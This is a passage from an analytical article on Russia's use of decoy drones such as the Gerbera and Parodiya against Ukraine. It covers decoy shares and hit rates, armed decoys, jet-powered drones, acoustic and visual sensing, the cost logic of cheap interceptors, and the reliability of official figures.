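For November, however, Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counted 6,421 drones in night attacks and thought it highly likely that few were decoys, while acknowledging that the number of decoys was unknown. Figures for jet-powered drones also vary, although their speed distinguishes them from decoys. Owl Insight counted 2,809 at night in November, whereas Ukraine's prime minister had said that Russia could launch 6,500 during the month, according to Myronyshena (2026), in *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered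 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*.

### Whether decoys help the attack drones

If decoys draw fire away from attack drones, more attack drones should get through on nights with many decoys. Anokhin's data on four large attacks in December 2025 allow a crude check of this.

| Night | Drones | Decoy share | Hits | Hits per strike drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 December | 653 | 54% | 60 | 20% |
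| 12–13 December | 465 | 42% | 48 | 18% |
| 22–23 December | 635 | 37% | 39 | 10% |
| 26–27 December | 519 | 42% | 25 | 8% |

The night with the largest share of decoys also had the highest hit rate, but the hit rates on the two nights with 42% decoys differ by a factor of two. Four nights are far too few to separate the effect of decoys from that of weather, routes and targets. The last column is correct only if no decoy hit anything.

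Smaller attacks often had much higher hit rates. On some days with 100 to 200 drones, 40% to 50% of all launches were hits, compared with about 5% in some of the largest attacks, although large attacks typically included a higher share of decoys. Anokhin attributes much of the smaller attacks' success to shorter flights, because their targets were near the front or the border.

Anokhin argues that in the largest attacks the drones serve mainly to exhaust air defences so that the more expensive missiles get through. The benefit of a decoy might therefore be a higher hit rate for the missiles. Measuring this benefit would require knowing which missiles the defenders could have stopped with the ammunition and attention they used on decoys.

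The definition of a hit affects the results. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation reports that 987 drones got past the defences in December, while Anokhin counts 886 hits. Anokhin calculates interceptions as launches minus hits, so a drone that crashed in a field without being shot at counts as intercepted.

### Decoys that carry something

Russia has always used the Gerbera as more than an empty decoy. The 2024 video also showed a version that carries explosives and another that collects radio signals. In October 2025, Ihnat said that decoys made up about 40% of the drones Russia used and warned that they could carry explosives, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. Anokhin adds that some decoys carry small munitions and that decoys also record video.

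Later versions of the Gerbera carried better navigation, stabilised cameras and modems that link drones into a network, according to HUR findings reported in Ukrinform's *Розвідка опублікувала дані про російський дрон «Гербера-2»* (2026). A drone with this equipment can be dangerous even without a warhead, because it might show its operators where the defenders are firing or relay signals to attack drones farther away.

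In November 2026, HUR described the Gerbera-2, an enlarged version of the Gerbera with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that the drone also has a rear-facing camera for spotting interceptors. HUR says an armed one turned up on Poland's Baltic coast in September.

Suppose 60 Shaheds and 40 Gerberas approach a city, and the defenders have 60 interceptors that never miss. If they pick targets at random, 24 Shaheds get through on average. With a perfect classifier, they could destroy every Shahed and leave the Gerberas alone. But if ten of the Gerberas carry warheads, those ten get through even though the classifier identified every aircraft correctly.

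The classifier is still useful in this example, because picking targets at random would be considerably worse, letting through 24 Shaheds and four armed Gerberas. Knowing a drone's type helps the defenders decide what to shoot first, but not what they can safely ignore. For that, they would need a sensor that reveals the payload, but a warhead inside the body may not noticeably change the radar echo or the image.

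The strength of a drone's radar echo does not reliably show how dangerous the drone is. C-UAS Hub relays a claim by General Chereshnia, a Ukrainian interceptor manufacturer, that Russia gave the Gerbera strike and reconnaissance roles because it is hard to see on radar and manoeuvres sharply. If so, an armed Gerbera could return a weaker echo than an unarmed Parodiya. The company sells a drone for shooting down Gerberas, so it has an interest in stressing the threat.

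A warhead, a good camera and a modem also add considerably to the price of a Gerbera, and HUR says the drone's equipment is now closer to that of the much more expensive Geran. But Russia doesn't need to arm every decoy. If some are armed and the defenders can't tell which, they have to treat all of them as possible threats.

### Mock missiles, jets and phantom targets

Kyiv Post dates the first Shahed with a real air-to-air missile to late 2025. Mock missiles followed, and they create a similar doubt at close range. A camera can show an interceptor pilot a missile under the drone, but probably not whether it works. Better cameras would help only if the copy is crude. A helicopter crew that can't tell the difference may keep its distance from a Shahed that has no working missile.

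Jet-powered drones are real threats, but they also make it harder for defenders to tell drones from missiles. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. The monthly total rose to more than 2,800 in August (Institute for the Study of War, 2026, citing Ihnat) and to more than 4,000 in October. Rushton gives their top speed as 600 kilometres an hour, not far below that of many cruise missiles. Speed alone is therefore a poor way to classify a track, and the classification matters because a gun crew or slow interceptor that can stop a Shahed may be useless against a missile.

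Speed helps rule out the present decoys. Small propeller aircraft such as the Gerbera and Parodiya cannot fly at 600 kilometres an hour, so a track that holds this speed is very unlikely to be one of them. Russia would need a jet-powered decoy to imitate such a track, and that would cost more.

Faster drones also give defenders less time to tell decoys from armed drones. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour covers 50 kilometres in 15 minutes, while one flying at 600 takes five. Welsch (2026) reports in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* that the interception rate fell from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July, mainly because of faster drones and the Banderol, a cross between a drone and a cruise missile. Speed and altitude seem to explain this decline better than deception.

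To create phantom targets, a drone would need a transmitter that returns altered copies of the radar's signal. The European defence company Leonardo advertises such a device, BriteCloud, as an expendable decoy that protects aircraft from radar-guided missiles by creating false targets. No public examination of wreckage appears to have found a comparable transmitter on a Gerbera or Parodiya. Russia may have little reason to fit one, because a passive reflector is simpler and cheaper.

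### Listening, looking and shooting cheaply

Ukraine's best-known new sensor system is Sky Fortress, a network of thousands of microphones on poles that pick up the sound of drone engines. Software combines the microphone data into tracks and sends them to mobile gun crews. In July 2024, General James Hecker, then commander of US air forces in Europe, said that the sensors cost a few hundred dollars each and that Ukraine had used the network to help shoot down 80 of 84 drones in one attack.

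That result is impressive, but it comes from a single attack, before Russia used the Gerbera in large numbers. It shows that cheap microphones can guide gun crews to loud, low-flying drones, but it doesn't show that they can identify decoys. A Parodiya's reflector does not change its sound, so the network could in principle reveal that an aircraft that looks large on radar is actually small. The Gerbera's smaller engine should also sound different from a Shahed's. No published measurements show how often the software tells them apart, particularly when dozens of engines are running at once.

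Jet drones are harder to track by sound. Sound from a drone 3 kilometres away takes about nine seconds to reach a microphone. In that time, a propeller drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour moves 500 metres, and a jet drone flying at 600 moves 1.5 kilometres. Software can correct for this if several microphones detect the same drone, but the crew has less time left to aim.

Visual confirmation is more direct. Gun crews use searchlights and thermal sights, and interceptor drone pilots watch the target through an onboard camera. At visual range, the target's shape and size may reveal its type. The interceptor is already in the air by then, so recognising a decoy saves the interceptor only if the pilot can still reach another target.

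Most evidence on combining sensors comes from drone crews searching for real equipment among decoys on the ground, which is a different problem from identifying decoy drones. The Snake Island Institute reports that these crews check several sensors, look for suspicious behaviour and compare sightings with databases. Some also use thermal analysis and image-recognition models. It concludes that full automation is not yet possible and that human judgement is still decisive, but gives no error rates. The drone crews can often watch a suspicious gun for hours, while an air defence crew may have a few minutes to assess an incoming drone.

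Cheap interceptors offer a way around the sorting problem. Let $p$ be the probability that a target is armed, $k$ the probability that a shot succeeds, $H$ the damage an armed drone would do and $c$ the cost of the shot. On cost alone, shooting is worthwhile if

$$p\,k\,H>c.$$

If an armed drone would cause $2 million in damage, a $1 million missile that succeeds 90% of the time is worth firing only when the target has at least a 56% chance of being armed. A $3,000 interceptor drone that succeeds half the time is worth launching when that chance is at least 0.3%. These prices and success rates are assumptions, but they show why distinguishing decoys from armed drones matters much more for defenders firing missiles. A target identified as a Gerbera with a 10% chance of carrying a warhead would justify the interceptor drone but not the missile.

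Cheap interceptor drones reduce the financial advantage of using decoys, but they need trained pilots, radar coverage and time to reach the target. A large enough group of decoys can still occupy every crew in an area.

Ukraine has quickly expanded its use of interceptor drones, which had destroyed more than 3,500 aircraft by May 2026, according to Harasym and colleagues. Militarnyi's *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2026) reports that one interceptor model shot down 1,200 Shaheds in a month. By Owl Insight's figures, Ukraine shot down 3,222 propeller drones at night in November, so the claim would give that model a very large share of Ukraine's shoot-downs.

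Ukraine shot down or jammed 91% of propeller-driven targets, including decoys, in the week of 22 to 28 November 2026, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). The October rate for conventional Shaheds, apparently without decoys, was 89%. If Ukraine had learned to recognise decoys and leave them alone, its interception rate for Shaheds and decoys together should have fallen.

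The two rates are close, so Ukraine probably stops decoys about as often as Shaheds. This is more consistent with engaging nearly every drone than with careful sorting. The comparison is rough, because the rates come from different months and jamming a decoy does not use up an interceptor. Still, it does not suggest that additional sensors have let Ukraine ignore many decoys.

In the same week, 255 jet drones and roughly 70 other drones got past the defences, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). Better sorting of propeller drones would do little to stop the jets, except where it freed crews or aircraft to deal with them.

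### Figures from two governments at war

Nearly all of these numbers come from governments and companies with something to gain. Russia's defence ministry said it destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, but it does not publish how many were launched or how many hit their targets. Owl Insight considers the figures almost certainly heavily manipulated, since photographs and videos keep showing targets that Ukrainian drones have hit.

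Ukraine publishes more, and its launch and interception totals allow some cross-checking. Its government has reasons to report high interception rates, which reassure the public, and to stress new dangers when it asks allies for weapons. The October statement contains both praise for the results against drones and a request for better defences against ballistic missiles. HUR's descriptions of armed Gerberas include photographs and lists of parts, which makes them more credible than a total alone. They show that Russia builds armed Gerberas, but not what fraction of Gerberas carry warheads.

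Wreckage is a biased sample. A decoy that glides into a field often survives well enough to photograph, while an armed drone that explodes may leave little to identify. Photographs may therefore make harmless decoys seem more common than they are.

The most useful evidence would be records of what each sensor detected, how the software and the operator first labelled the track, and what the defenders fired at it. Matching those records with wreckage would show how often decoys fooled a radar and whether microphone or camera data corrected the mistake. Ukraine presumably holds much of this material, but publishing it during the war would show Russia which decoys work.
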